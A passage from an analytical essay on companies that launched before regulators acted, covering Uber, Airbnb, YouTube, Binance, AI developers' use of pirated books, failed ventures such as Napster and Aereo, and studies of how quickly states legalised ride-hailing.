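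Kalanick resigned in 2017 because investors had lost patience. According to ICIJ, they were concerned about workplace culture, including allegations of sexual harassment, discrimination and bullying. Investors had known for years that Uber launched without permission, and had kept valuing it more highly. By the time he resigned, the company had also put self-driving cars on San Francisco's streets without the state's permit. Uber listed on the stock market in May 2019. Kalanick stayed on the board until the end of that year, and sold shares worth more than $2.5 billion.

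Uber says that it has changed, and Hazelbaker pointed out in 2022 that 90% of its employees had joined since Dara Khosrowshahi replaced Kalanick. A later dispute in California suggests that the change is incomplete. According to *Teen Safety, Uber's Protests, and the Democratic Process*, a critical commentary, Uber knew by 5 January 2024 that the state commission viewed its service for teenagers unfavorably. It asked for approval in March and received the commission's new requirements on 30 October, with 30 days to comply. It planned to continue the service until 23 December, 353 days after that first notice. This episode was much milder than those of 2014, because Uber asked for approval and set a date to stop, but it kept selling the service while it waited for an answer.

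### What investors and founders said

Yishan Wong argued that Airbnb would be established worldwide before anyone could regulate it. He based this on a broader view of law. Barry and Pollman quote him as writing that the law and its enforcement "are often defined by the will of the people". Wong thought a business that grossly violates the law usually survives if many people like it, because legislators change the law, or officials settle the grey area in its favour or enforce the rule loosely.

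His condition was that the company must keep benefiting its customers. For Airbnb, he named travellers and would-be hosts. He did not mention the neighbours of a rented flat or tenants looking for a home, whom rules on short-term letting partly exist to protect. A business can harm people like these even when it is popular with its users.

Wong had been an early employee of PayPal and invested in start-ups, so he knew how people in Silicon Valley reasoned about such risks. But he was explaining Airbnb's survival from outside the company, in an answer on the question-and-answer site Quora. His answer is therefore good evidence that investors knew of the strategy, but not of what Airbnb's founders intended. Another respondent to the same question, whose reply is preserved in Ribbonfarm's *Why has Airbnb not been sued or regulated out of existence*, gave a more innocent explanation. He or she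 argued that people may do whatever the law does not explicitly prohibit, and doubted that a home with paying guests was a hotel.

Airbnb's statements are mostly about politics. In 2015 it spent $8.4 million to defeat a San Francisco ballot measure that would have limited short-term rentals, and more than 2,000 volunteers knocked on about 285,000 doors. It then announced plans for clubs of hosts and guests in 100 American cities to campaign against local restrictions. Because campaigning is legal, its policy chief could say openly, "We'll spend what it takes to succeed."

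Investors could also help a company politically. Uber's staff used the term "strategic investors" for rich people with political connections who would have a financial reason to help the company abroad. The French telecoms owner Xavier Niel invested $10 million, and the fashion magnate Bernard Arnault put in $5 million. MacGann wrote that Uber did not need Arnault's money but that he could be a useful ally "to win France". A fund with 20 companies in its portfolio can spread its legal risk across them, while investors like Arnault and Niel were in a position to reduce that risk.

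### YouTube: knowledge without liability

The media company Viacom sued YouTube in 2007 and obtained e-mails in which the founders had discussed copyright enforcement during the company's first year. The federal appeals court in New York quoted several of them in its 2012 opinion. In July 2005 Chad Hurley told his co-founders that they needed to reject some Bud Light commercials that users had uploaded. Steve Chen asked to keep them for a while, since "another week or two can't hurt", and Jawed Karim replied that he had put all 28 back.

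The next month Hurley worried about a CNN clip of the space shuttle. Chen replied that if they left it up, somebody with influence at CNN would have to see it and contact the legal department. About two weeks later YouTube would receive a cease-and-desist letter and take the clip down. Chen expected enforcement to come late and to have no consequence for YouTube beyond losing the clip.

American copyright law made that a reasonable forecast. A 1998 statute protects websites that host users' uploads if they remove infringing material when they learn of it. A site does not lose this protection by being generally aware that some uploads infringe. Viacom therefore had to prove that YouTube knew about particular clips in the lawsuit, and the Bud Light and CNN clips did not belong to Viacom.

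A district judge ruled for YouTube in 2010. The appeals court sent the case back because a jury might find that the founders had known about specific Viacom clips, but the district judge ruled for YouTube again in 2013. The parties settled in 2014, reportedly without payment, though Viacom had asked for $1 billion. YouTube answered the charge of bad faith by alleging that Viacom's own marketers had secretly uploaded clips to promote its programmes, which would have made it hard for YouTube's staff to know which uploads were unauthorised.

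YouTube's founders sold the company to Google for $1.65 billion in October 2006, five months before Viacom sued, so they were safe from the lawsuit's outcome.

### Binance: intent that the company admitted

The evidence about Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange that Changpeng Zhao founded in 2017, is much stronger because the company pleaded guilty. In November 2023 it admitted failing to register as a money-transmitting business, failing to keep proper controls against money laundering and violating sanctions law. Zhao pleaded guilty to a related charge. He admitted knowing that Binance served American users and therefore had to register and set up those controls, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Binance and CEO Plead Guilty to Federal Charges in $4B Resolution*.

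Binance's reason for not complying was commercial. The charging document, quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *CEO of world's largest crypto exchange pleads guilty* (2023), alleged that Binance had decided that compliance would limit its ability "to attract and maintain U.S. users". In *Attorney General Merrick B. Garland Delivers Remarks*, Garland gave the fullest version of a September 2019 chat in which Zhao wrote that Binance would not have been as big if it had blocked American users from the first day, and would have had no American revenue for two years. Zhao added that it was "better to ask for forgiveness than permission".

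Many founders have used that phrase, and ICIJ found it at Uber too. Zhao, a chief executive, used it when he knew which law applied and what obeying it would cost. He also called the situation a "grey zone", but his guilty plea makes it hard to believe he was uncertain about the duty to register.

Binance bet on weak enforcement and also hid its American customers. In 2019 it announced that it would block American users and opened a separate, registered exchange for them. Meanwhile its staff helped the most valuable American customers stay, for example by opening new accounts for them through offshore entities. After one internal report showed that 16% of registered users were American, the next one labelled them "UNKWN", for unknown.

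Binance agreed to forfeit $2.5 billion, pay a $1.8 billion fine, and accept an independent monitor for three years. The Justice Department put Binance's profit from American users at $1.6 billion between August 2017 and October 2022. On those figures alone, the $4.3 billion penalty would have deterred a company that thought it had more than about a 37% chance of having to pay it. But the $1.6 billion leaves out the value of being the world's largest exchange, a position Garland said Binance reached partly through its crimes. Binance still held that position in October 2026, according to PBS News' *Binance flags 'potential security issue,' says approximately $6.3 billion impacted* (2026).

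Zhao resigned as chief executive, agreed to a $50 million fine and served four months in prison. President Trump pardoned him in October 2025. FintecDaily's *探访加密货币大佬赵长鹏* (2026), a Chinese-language profile, reports that he is still Binance's majority owner and estimates his fortune at $114 billion, which would make his fine about 0.04% of his wealth.

Critics called the pardon an exchange of favours, because Binance had business dealings with a cryptocurrency company that Trump and his sons had founded. *Trump's pardons forgive financial crimes that came with hundreds of millions* (Auston-Babcock and Shannon, 2026) reports that the White House says it considers pardons for people whom the previous administration "overprosecuted". Nobody in 2019 could have counted on a pardon, but a founder deciding today whether to break a federal rule can imagine one as another way to escape the consequences.

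### AI training data: two separate bets

Developers train large language models on enormous collections of text, and books are among the most useful parts. Most modern books are under copyright. Developers who copied them without permission bet that training without a licence is lawful and that it did not matter where the copies came from. Courts have treated these two bets differently.

The first bet rests on fair use, a doctrine in American law that permits some copying without the owner's consent. Courts weigh the purpose of the copying, the nature of the original work, how much was copied and the effect on the market for the original. Developers argue that a model extracts patterns of language from books and does not republish them, so the copying has a new purpose and the model does not replace the books. Authors answer that developers copy whole books for profit, and that a model can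 flood the market with competing text. The developers' argument is respectable, and the law was unclear for a developer who relied on it.

Downloading books from pirate sites is harder to defend. In 2024, three authors brought a class action, *Bartz v. Anthropic*, against the developer of the Claude models. Judge William Alsup wrote that an Anthropic co-founder downloaded millions of books in 2021 and 2022 from collections that he knew, or could easily tell, were pirated. Alsup wrote that the company could have bought books but wanted to avoid what its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the "legal/practice/business slog". The company later became "not so gung ho" about training on pirated books, for legal reasons, but kept the files. In 2024 it began buying printed books in bulk and scanning them.

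These passages establish that Anthropic knew where the files came from and had a lawful, slower alternative. They don't show that anyone at the company estimated the chance of a lawsuit and judged the risk worth taking. The wish to save time and trouble is enough to explain the choice, and a company in a hurry may never have weighed that risk.

The Meta documents contain more about how the company expected officials to react. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, another authors' lawsuit, court papers unsealed in early 2025 included an internal memo about LibGen, a large pirate library. According to the memo, Meta's team had approval to use the collection after staff took the question to "MZ", the initials of Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive. It also included a warning that press reports about Meta using "a dataset we know to be pirated" might weaken the company's position in negotiations with regulators.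 One engineer remarked that downloading pirated files on a company laptop did not feel right. Meta had earlier discussed licences with publishers, and it maintained throughout that its use of the books was fair.

Antonio Rodriguez of the venture capital firm Matrix was an early backer of Suno, which makes software that generates songs. In a rare statement from an investor, he told *Rolling Stone* in March 2024 that if Suno had had deals with record labels when it started, he "probably wouldn't have invested in it". He thought the company had needed to build its product without such constraints, and he described a lawsuit from the labels as a risk his firm had accepted.

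The major labels sued Suno three months later and quoted Rodriguez in their complaint. He plainly knew the risk and preferred an unlicensed company. But he wanted freedom to design the product, which is a little different from wanting the legal risk because it keeps rivals away. Suno argued fair use in court. In November 2025 it settled with one of the labels, Warner Music, and agreed to develop licensed models. That same month it raised money at a valuation of $2.45 billion. Suno thus bought a licence after it had become valuable, as Rodriguez had preferred.

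### How the courts have ruled

American courts have reached three main decisions on fair use and AI training.

| Case | Court and date | What the developer copied | Decision on fair use |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Bartz v. Anthropic* | Federal district court in San Francisco, June 2025 | Books, including more than 7 million pirated copies | Accepted for training, rejected for keeping pirated copies in a permanent library |
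| *Kadrey v. Meta* | Federal district court in San Francisco, June 2025 | Books, including copies from pirate libraries | Accepted, because the authors had not produced enough evidence of harm to their market |
| *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence* | Federal appeals court for the Third Circuit, September 2026 | 2,243 summaries of legal points from the research service Westlaw | Rejected, because Ross trained a product to compete with Westlaw |

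Developers won the first two cases on the main question, fair use, but the wins were narrow. The judge in the Meta case, Vince Chhabria, wrote that training on protected works without permission would be illegal in many circumstances, and he blamed the plaintiffs' lawyers for making the wrong arguments. Both decisions covered only the uses and evidence in each case, as EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* points out, and neither binds other courts.

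Ross Intelligence, which lost the third case, was a small legal research company. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides With Thomson Reuters In Battle Over AI Training* (2026) reported that the judges upheld an earlier ruling of infringement. It was the first decision on AI training by an American appeals court, and the two sides of the wider dispute read it differently. In *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, written for a group that represents copyright owners, Madigan (2026) applies the court's reasoning to chatbots and image generators. According to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*, the judges stressed that the case did not involve generative AI, but copyright lawyers expected others to test the reasoning in pending cases almost at once. Ross copied from a direct competitor to build a substitute for that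 competitor's service. Authors and AI developers are still arguing over whether a general chatbot substitutes for a novel in the same way.

Ross shut its service in 2021, long before it lost the case, citing the cost of the lawsuit (Brinsa, 2026, *Fair Use Looks Past the Model*). Anthropic and Meta could afford to wait for a ruling, but a company with little money can lose its business years before a court decides whether it broke the law.

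### The Anthropic settlement

Alsup's decision left Anthropic facing a trial over the pirated library, and in September 2025 the company agreed to settle for $1.5 billion, the largest known copyright settlement in the United States. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín gave final approval in July 2026. The settlement covers more than 482,000 books at about $3,000 each, and authors or publishers had claimed about 91% of them by the time of approval, according to AP (2026).

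Some authors objected that the $1.5 billion settlement was too small. Potential damages ran into the hundreds of billions of dollars, according to Reuters' *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 bil. settlement of copyright lawsuit* (2026). For the books in the settlement alone, statutory damages would range from about $360 million, at the lowest ordinary rate of $750 per work, to about $72 billion, at the maximum rate of $150,000 for wilful infringement. The settlement was about four times the lower total, or 2% of the higher one. Martínez-Olguín overruled the objections, finding that they did not rest on "a realistic assessment" of what a trial might bring. Some copyright owners opted out and are suing separately.

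The $1.5 billion payment was only about 0.8% of Anthropic's value, which investors had put at $183 billion a few days before the company announced the deal. Anthropic had to destroy the pirated files but kept its models, and no court ordered it to give up what it had built or earned with the files' help.

A better test of deterrence is to compare the settlement with the cost of obeying the law. At an assumed $20 each, buying the 7 million pirated copies would have cost $140 million, roughly a tenth of the settlement. (The true cost would include scanning but exclude duplicates.) A company that foresaw a $1.5 billion payment would have saved money by pirating the books only if it put the chance of paying below about 9%. On these figures, the settlement was a real penalty rather than a discounted licence fee. But the calculation leaves out the time Anthropic saved. Having the books a year or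 two earlier could have been worth far more than $140 million to a young company racing better-funded rivals.

The settlement also shows other developers that their legal risk lies in how they obtain books. They can buy books and scan them, as Anthropic later did, and rely on the part of Alsup's ruling that favours training. When the court approved the settlement, Anthropic's deputy general counsel, Aparna Sridhar, said that the fair use ruling "remains the law today". That overstates the ruling's reach, because a single district judge's decision settles the question only for that case. *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (Williams, 2026) concluded on 5 November that US courts had not decided generally whether AI companies may train on copyrighted work.

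CCIA, the technology industry's trade association, regards a group of lawsuits against OpenAI as the most important opportunity to resolve whether training AI on copyrighted work is fair use. Its paper *AI and Copyrights* (2026) argues that the court should find that it is. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so even if the court rejects that argument, the company will have had about four years to sell the product and build its customer base before the ruling.

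## Case histories compared: which companies won and which lost

A company that keeps selling while a legal question is open gains time, but some companies have gained years and still closed once the question was decided. *Made to be Broken?* (Lucas, Fuller and Packard, 2022) studies new ventures whose main product or activity conflicts with state rules. It separates "black market" ventures, which break a fairly clear rule and rely on patchy enforcement, from "gray market" ventures, which rely on an unsettled reading of the rule. According to the Lazaridis Institute's *Designed to defy the status quo*, the paper's black market example is the insurance broker Zenefits, and its gray market examples are the payments company Square and the television service Aereo. Square won and Aereo lost, so having an arguable reading of the law does not determine the outcome.

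### Companies that kept their business

When Airbnb started in San Francisco in 2008, city law banned most residential lets of less than 30 days. Airbnb's business depended on the city not pursuing thousands of individual hosts, and for more than six years the city largely left them alone. In February 2015 San Francisco legalised short lets by permanent residents who registered, with a limit of 90 nights a year when the host was away.

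Housing groups and the hotel workers' union wanted stricter rules and put Proposition F on the November 2015 ballot. It would have limited every short let to 75 nights a year, fined websites $250 to $1,000 a day for each illegal listing, and let people living within 100 feet sue the website, according to Ballotpedia's *City of San Francisco Initiative to Restrict Short-Term Rentals, Proposition F*. Opponents raised $9.0 million, almost all from Airbnb, or about $81 for each No vote. Supporters raised $1.1 million, or about $13 for each Yes vote. In the No campaign's advertisements, hosts said that letting a room helped them pay for childcare or support elderly parents. The measure lost 55.6% to 44.4%. The spending may also have lost Airbnb some votes. The Los Angeles Times' *Airbnb wins in San Francisco, and so does Mayor Ed Lee* (2015) quoted a voter who backed the measure largely because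 of the funding gap.

Airbnb had preserved a San Francisco rule that most of its hosts were ignoring. In March 2016 it had 7,046 hosts in the city, but the registration office had received only 1,647 applications, Fortune (2016) reported. About a quarter of the entire homes listed exceeded the 90-night limit, averaging 200 nights. The city then made the websites liable, with fines of up to $1,000 for each illegal booking. Airbnb and its rival HomeAway sued in June 2016. A federal judge rejected their three main arguments that November, and in May 2017 the companies agreed to list only registered homes and send the city a monthly list of them, according to the San Francisco City Attorney's *Deal protects homes, clears way for city enforcement* (2017).

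Airbnb's San Francisco listings fell from roughly 8,900 in August 2017 to just over 4,000 by the time enforcement began in January 2018 (CBS News' *6,000 Short-Term Rentals Disappear From San Francisco Almost Overnight*). Airbnb had spent millions to defeat fines on websites, but it faced them within a year of the vote. Still, it avoided the lower cap and lawsuits from neighbours, and it kept a legal business in the city.

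DraftKings and FanDuel run daily fantasy sports contests, in which users pay to pick a team of real athletes and win prizes if those athletes play well. Whether this is illegal gambling depends on state law. The companies stayed out of five states where the law looked unfavourable and operated in the other 45, and each spent more than $100 million on television advertising. In November 2015 New York's attorney general ordered them to stop taking entries in the state, where DraftKings alone had over half a million customers.

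DraftKings and FanDuel both sued and kept operating. In March 2016 they agreed to temporarily stop accepting entry fees in New York (Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, 2016), and that August the state legalised their contests. In October each paid $6 million to settle claims of false advertising (CBS News' *DraftKings, FanDuel Agree To $12M Settlement With NY*), which Xconomy's *FanDuel, DraftKings Settle NY Lawsuit, Ending Yearlong Legal Battle* called a relatively small price for continuing to operate in the state. The payments were at most 6% of what the companies had spent on television advertising. Massachusetts also regulated the contests first, issuing rules in 2016, and in 2017 each company paid $1.3 million over its conduct before those rules (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, 2017).

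Tesla is a weaker example of a bet on non-enforcement, because it mostly contested the law openly. For over fifty years, the large carmakers had failed to loosen the state laws that required them to sell through independent dealers. Tesla opened its own showrooms where it thought it could. Dealers in Massachusetts sued in 2012, and in 2014 the state's highest court ruled that the law protected dealers only from the manufacturers whose cars they sold. Tesla had no dealers, so no dealer could sue it under that law. Maryland's legislature made an exception for Tesla in 2015. In Texas, Tesla spent more than half a million dollars a year on lobbyists, some of them former aides to the governor, but did not get the state's ban on direct sales lifted.

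Square sells small shops a card reader that works with a phone, collects their customers' payments and passes the money to the shops. Regulators in several states said this required a money-transmitter licence. Square argued that the licensing laws concerned sending money from one person to another. If it was wrong, it risked felony charges in some states. Illinois ordered it to stop in early 2013, about three years after it launched. According to the Lazaridis Institute, Square kept adding customers, and regulators eventually accepted that the rules did not apply to it.

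### Companies that had to stop

Napster, launched in 1999, let people copy music from one another's computers. It stored no songs itself and was counting on courts to rule that it was not responsible for its users' copying. The record companies sued within six months. In July 2000 a federal judge ordered Napster to stop the trade in copyrighted songs. An appeals court upheld most of the ruling in 2001, and Napster shut down that summer.

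Aereo streamed broadcast television to subscribers over the internet without paying the broadcasters. Copyright law requires a licence to show a programme to the public, so Aereo assigned each subscriber a separate tiny antenna and argued that every transmission was private. Broadcasters sued as it was launching in 2012. Aereo won in two lower courts but lost in the Supreme Court in June 2014. Barry and Pollman note that Aereo lobbied Congress and the communications regulator without success before and after the ruling. It filed for bankruptcy that November.

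Uber launched UberPop in Amsterdam in July 2014, letting drivers without a taxi licence carry passengers in their own cars. It argued that the Dutch taxi law was unclear and out of date. A court ruled against the service after five months, but Uber kept it running for another eleven months. Pelzer, Frenken and Boon traced the dispute in *Institutional entrepreneurship in the platform economy*, using 322 newspaper articles and interviews with officials, the taxi trade and journalists, though Uber declined to be interviewed.

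The transport inspectorate responded by raising its penalties. It first charged Uber €10,000 per violation, up to a total of €100,000. Once Uber reached that limit, the inspectorate charged €50,000 for every UberPop driver it stopped, up to €1 million, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Taxibeleid* (2015), a junior minister's letter to the Dutch parliament. Uber took 20% of each fare, so the penalty for one stopped driver equaled its commission on €250,000 of rides. By August 2015 the service appeared to be carrying only regular customers. Uber paid €450,000 in fines that year (DutchNews' *Uber paid €450,000 in Dutch fines last year* (2016)) and closed UberPop in November.

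Criminal penalties followed more than three years later. The Public Prosecution Service's *Uber pays more than 2.3 million for violating Taxi Act* (2019) reports a settlement of €2,025,000 in fines, the confiscation of €309,409 in profit, and 90 hours of community service for the person who ran the launch. The fines were six and a half times the profit. Judged on profit alone, UberPop would have been worth running only if Uber had thought it had less than about a 13% chance of paying the settlement. But Uber was trying to open the Dutch market to unlicensed drivers, which would have been worth much more than the profit from UberPop.

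Zenefits gave small employers free personnel software and earned commissions by selling them health insurance. Every state requires insurance sellers to hold a licence, and some Zenefits staff did not have one. The company's founder, Parker Conrad, also wrote a program that let employees skip part of California's compulsory training, which makes this partly a case of concealment. Conrad resigned in February 2016, about three years after the company started, amid alleged violations in seven states. His successor, David Sacks, told staff in an e-mail that many of the company's compliance controls had been "inadequate" (Griffith, 2016, *When Software Tries to Eat Regulation*). California later imposed a $7 million penalty and suspended half of it. Zenefits survived at a much lower valuation.

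Theranos offered blood tests from a finger prick in Walgreens pharmacies from 2013. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had long chosen not to review tests that a laboratory designed and used itself, so Theranos could start selling most of its tests without showing the FDA that they worked, and they often did not. The separate federal agency that certifies laboratories inspected Theranos's California laboratory in late 2015 and revoked its certificate in July 2016. The company closed in 2018, and its founder, Elizabeth Holmes, later went to prison for defrauding investors. Theranos relied on a real gap in enforcement, but it also lied about its technology, so its collapse is weak evidence of what happens to companies that merely start early.

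23andMe began selling genetic tests by post in 2007, with reports on customers' risk of disease. In 2010 the FDA told the company that its test was a medical device. 23andMe applied for clearance in 2012, but advertised the reports heavily before getting it. In November 2013 the FDA sent a warning letter telling it to stop. The agency feared, for example, that a woman wrongly told she had a high risk of breast cancer might have unnecessary surgery. 23andMe withdrew the health reports within weeks but kept selling ancestry reports. The FDA authorised a first health report in 2015 and reports on the risk of ten conditions in 2017.

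| Company | Rule | What it was counting on | Who acted | Time from launch to decisive action | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airbnb, San Francisco | Ban, later limits, on short lets | City would not pursue hosts | City government | Over nine years | Legal, with about half its listings |
| DraftKings and FanDuel, New York | Gambling law | Contests would count as skill | State attorney general | About six years for FanDuel, three for DraftKings | A pause of some months, then legalisation |
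| Tesla | Bans on direct sales | States would make exceptions | Dealers and state officials | Varied by state | Won in some states, lost in others |
| Square | Money-transmitter licences | Rules would not cover card payments | State regulators | About three years | Kept operating |
| Napster | Copyright | Users alone would be liable | Record companies, through the courts | About one year | Closed |
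| Aereo | Copyright | Separate antennas would make showings private | Broadcasters, through the courts | Just over two years | Closed |
| UberPop, Netherlands | Taxi licences | Parliament would change the law | Inspectorate, courts and prosecutors | Five months to a ruling, sixteen to closure | Service closed, Uber stayed |
| Zenefits | Insurance licences | Nobody would check its sellers | State insurance departments | About three years | Founder left, company shrank |
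| Theranos | Laboratory standards | FDA would not review its tests | Federal laboratory regulator | Almost three years | Closed |
| 23andMe | Approval of medical devices | Reports would count as information | FDA | Six years | Stopped, then returned with approval |
| Josephine | Food safety permits | Legislature would act in time | County health officials | 22 months from first letters to closure | Closed before the law passed |

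### What separated them

Napster and Aereo both lost to private companies that sought court orders against them, and a fine was never the main threat. But a court that can stop a product may also approve it, as the Supreme Court did with Sony's video recorder. Barry and Pollman cite research showing that most of the justices were still inclined to rule against Sony after oral argument. Sony had one advantage over Napster because people mostly used the recorder to watch programmes later, which the Court considered lawful.

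Even a court order can come too late to matter. In December 2015 a New York judge ordered DraftKings and FanDuel to stop operating in the state, but an appeals court suspended the order the same day. The companies spent the following months lobbying for a new law.

The threat of losing a licence explains why Zenefits replaced its chief executive so quickly. An insurance broker cannot sell insurance without a licence, just as a laboratory cannot test blood without a certificate. States could not use this threat against Square, which they said was operating without a licence it needed. Regulators therefore have the least leverage over a company that never applied. 23andMe had no licence to lose either, yet it obeyed the FDA's letter, while Uber ignored a letter it received in San Francisco. 23andMe had reason to comply because the FDA can seize products and ask a court for an injunction, and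 because the company needed the agency's goodwill for every health report it might want to sell in future.

Harming identifiable people hurt a company most when those people were its own customers. Theranos had to void or correct tens of thousands of test results, and patients who had relied on them were not going to campaign for the company. Airbnb's critics could also point to identifiable victims. The deputy director of a Chinatown housing organisation described tenants who gave in to a landlord's pressure to move out and then saw their homes on Airbnb at a much higher price. Airbnb still won the vote, because such tenants were far fewer than the people who liked the service or did not mind it. DraftKings and FanDuel are a partial exception. Their advertising allegedly misled their own customers, but many customers still supported them, perhaps because losing an entry fee is much less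 frightening than a wrong diagnosis.

Organised opponents were most effective when they had a right to sue. American car dealers gave more than $15 million to state and local candidates in 2011 and 2012, while Tesla gave $500, but that influence didn't help Massachusetts dealers in court because they had no standing. Record companies and broadcasters could sue directly because they owned the copyrights. Opponents could also win without leading the lawsuit, as the Dutch taxi trade did. It had influence with the transport ministry, which controlled both taxi policy and enforcement. Pelzer and colleagues contrast this with the United States, where taxi companies tended to restrict ride-hailing successfully when cities made the rules, but struggled to organise when states did.

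Founders talk about user support more than any other factor, but it has the most exceptions. Napster had tens of millions of users and still lost. More than 16,000 people signed Uber's Dutch petition, with little effect, and Uber's airline, bank and credit card partners ended their partnerships as the court case approached. The ministry would not treat Uber as a legitimate partner in writing new rules while UberPop was still breaking the old ones. Pelzer and colleagues suggest that Uber might have done better by suspending the service after the ruling and negotiating. That is plausible, but the ministry also objected to unlicensed drivers in principle, so Uber might have lost anyway.

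Tesla won legal changes in several states even though it had relatively few customers. Theranos had two former secretaries of state, Henry Kissinger and George Shultz, on its board, but political connections could not make up for the lack of a working product.

*Proof Startups Can't Afford to Ignore the Law* (Klain, 2016) argues that popular support no longer protected DraftKings, Theranos and Zenefits by the time regulators turned on them. Klain, a venture firm's general counsel and former White House aide, wrote that the public "roots for underdogs, not unicorns", meaning start-ups worth over a billion dollars. He was right about Theranos and Zenefits, but five months later New York legalised DraftKings' contests. A better explanation of the difference is that a legislature could solve DraftKings' problem by deciding that its contests were not gambling, while no change in the law could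 have made Theranos's blood tests accurate.

The cases largely fit Barry and Pollman's view that companies do better in state and local politics than in federal court, though that view is partly based on the same companies. Airbnb, Tesla and the fantasy sports companies could take their disputes to voters or state legislators, while Napster and Aereo had to defend themselves before federal judges under a national law. UberPop is the main exception, since Dutch politicians could have legalised it and chose not to. Parliament voted to allow cities to experiment with such services, but by early 2019 none had set up an experiment with UberPop.

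A company that loses its bet on weak enforcement can still survive if it has a lawful product to fall back on. Uber had introduced a cheap service with licensed Dutch drivers two months before it closed UberPop. 23andMe could support itself with ancestry reports, and Zenefits could use licensed sellers. Napster and Aereo had no lawful product that customers wanted nearly as much. A company with a lawful fallback risks less by breaking a rule, and a regulator can stop the unlawful part without destroying the whole business.

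### Josephine and the cost of asking

Josephine, a San Francisco Bay Area start-up, helped people sell home-cooked meals to their neighbours. Many of its cooks were immigrant women or parents at home with children. The company knew that selling such meals was illegal in California. Its first investor predicted in an early e-mail that it would eventually have to lead a campaign to change food policy, as Uber and Airbnb had done in their industries. A former employee tells the story in Nextgov's *Should Startups Ask For Permission or Beg For Forgiveness?*.

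Josephine was only partly a case of asking permission first, because its cooks were already selling. In April 2016, county health officials delivered cease-and-desist letters to about a dozen of them at home. The company had attracted attention partly by campaigning openly, although most of its investors had advised it to keep a low profile and grow. It then chose to make a serious attempt to change the law rather than follow Uber's approach. It drafted a bill with the association of California's local health directors, held town-hall meetings, and won the support of Portland's mayor while that city was investigating Uber's use of Greyball.

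Josephine's campaign took more than three years. The company ran out of money in February 2018, and one of its founders finished the campaign as an unpaid volunteer. California's legislature passed the bill unanimously that August, and the governor signed it in September. The law let home cooks apply for permits starting in 2019, in counties that chose to take part.

Josephine therefore lost its business by seeking permission first, and any later company could use the law it had worked for. Venture investors have little reason to fund a benefit that rivals share. Defiance might not have saved Josephine, which had about ten full-time staff in early 2016, and many small food companies fail without any legal trouble. Its cooks, who had the most to lose from an inspector's visit, would also have borne much of the risk. 23andMe waited more than three years to bring back its disease-risk reports,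 but it had another product and far more money. A legal route that takes three years is open mainly to companies that can afford to earn nothing from the forbidden product in the meantime.

Regulators can favor companies that wait for permission over those that don't. In 2018 several companies put rental scooters on San Francisco's streets without permission, and the city ordered them off and quickly created a permit scheme. The former Josephine employee presents this as a case of launching first making the government act faster. But that August the city gave the permits to two companies that had not launched early and rejected those that had.

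### What the famous cases leave out

Journalists and scholars wrote about these companies because they grew large or failed dramatically, so the comparison, like the court records, misses start-ups that closed early. They probably outnumber the famous companies, and leaving them out makes enforcement look slower and weaker than it is. The comparison may also miss small successes, such as a company that broke a minor licensing rule for ten years without anyone noticing.

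Ten disputes and one comparison case are too few to measure five factors separately, especially since the factors overlap. Copyright cases combine a national law, federal judges and wealthy opponents with standing to sue, so we can't tell from Napster and Aereo which of these mattered most. The result also depends on when one looks. Airbnb seemed to have won outright in San Francisco in November 2015, and DraftKings and FanDuel seemed to have lost New York in March 2016.

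*Uber Über Regulation?* avoids part of the problem by choosing cities by size instead of fame. It examined the 40 largest cities in the United States and found that 31 (77.5%) had approved ride-hailing companies. Established interest groups limited that acceptance only somewhat. Uber's American victories therefore went beyond a few well-publicised fights, but the study covers a single industry whose leading companies had enough money to keep fighting in dozens of cities at once.

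## Statistical studies of how fast the law gave way and who gained

Researchers can avoid some of the bias towards famous cases by studying every state or city that a company entered, whatever the outcome. Ride-hailing suits this approach because Uber and Lyft launched much the same service in many American states and cities within a few years. Uber made about 90% of its UberX launches between the summer of 2013 and the summer of 2015, according to *Entrepreneurship, innovation, and political competition* (Paik, Kang and Seamans, 2019).

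### How quickly states legalised ride-hailing

Deerfield and Elert (2022), in *Entrepreneurship and Regulatory Voids*, measured how long each state took to legalise ride-hailing after the service launched there. They used survival analysis to estimate which features of a state made legalisation more likely in any given period. This method can include states that had not yet legalised it. They found that states with greater regulatory freedom, meaning lighter existing regulation, legalised sooner.

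That is a correlation among only 50 states, and lightly regulated states may differ in their politics or in the strength of their taxi companies. The date of a law is also weak evidence of how strictly a state enforced its earlier rules, which matters a great deal to a company betting on weak enforcement. Two states might each take two years to legalise, with one fining drivers throughout and the other ignoring them.

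Most states passed ride-hailing laws quickly. *Ridescore 2015* (2015), a study by the free-market think tank R Street, found that 29 states and the District of Columbia had them by December 2015. *Uber State Interference* (2018), a critical report by the labour group NELP, found that by January 2018, 41 states had taken away some or all of their cities' power to set standards for the industry. A company facing a hostile city council could therefore often get what it wanted from the state.

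*By the People and for the People* (Wen, Walker and Yue, 2024) compares how ride-hailing companies' lobbying and their campaigns asking riders to sign online petitions affected state laws between 2012 and 2019. A state without a ride-hailing law was more than four times as likely to pass one if the companies ran a petition campaign. More lobbying also predicted legalisation.

But the petitions also seem to have led to stricter safety rules. Wen and colleagues counted how many of four rules each state imposed: insurance above the level the companies had agreed with insurers, fingerprint checks, commercial licences and annual vehicle inspections. States where the companies had campaigned scored about 75% higher than similar states, while heavier lobbying was associated with a lower score. One explanation is that a petition makes legislators think about passengers, who want a service that is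 both legal and safe. This fits the finding that petitions were linked to stricter rules only where riders could write their own messages.

Companies probably campaigned hardest where they expected trouble, so those places may have been headed for strict rules anyway. Wen and colleagues tried to correct for this using protests by Airbnb hosts, which help predict where Uber campaigned but should not directly affect ride-hailing law. That assumption is questionable, because a state with many angry Airbnb hosts may also have politicians who like to regulate, and they make no causal claim. Still, Uber's petition campaigns peaked in 2015 and then fell sharply while it kept hiring lobbyists, perhaps because the company had also noticed that strict rules tended to follow its campaigns.

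### Which cities banned it

Paik and colleagues studied 174 American cities that UberX entered between 2011 and 2015. Sixty-two of them, or 36%, banned ride-hailing shortly after it arrived. Uber had no initial ban to fight in the other 112.

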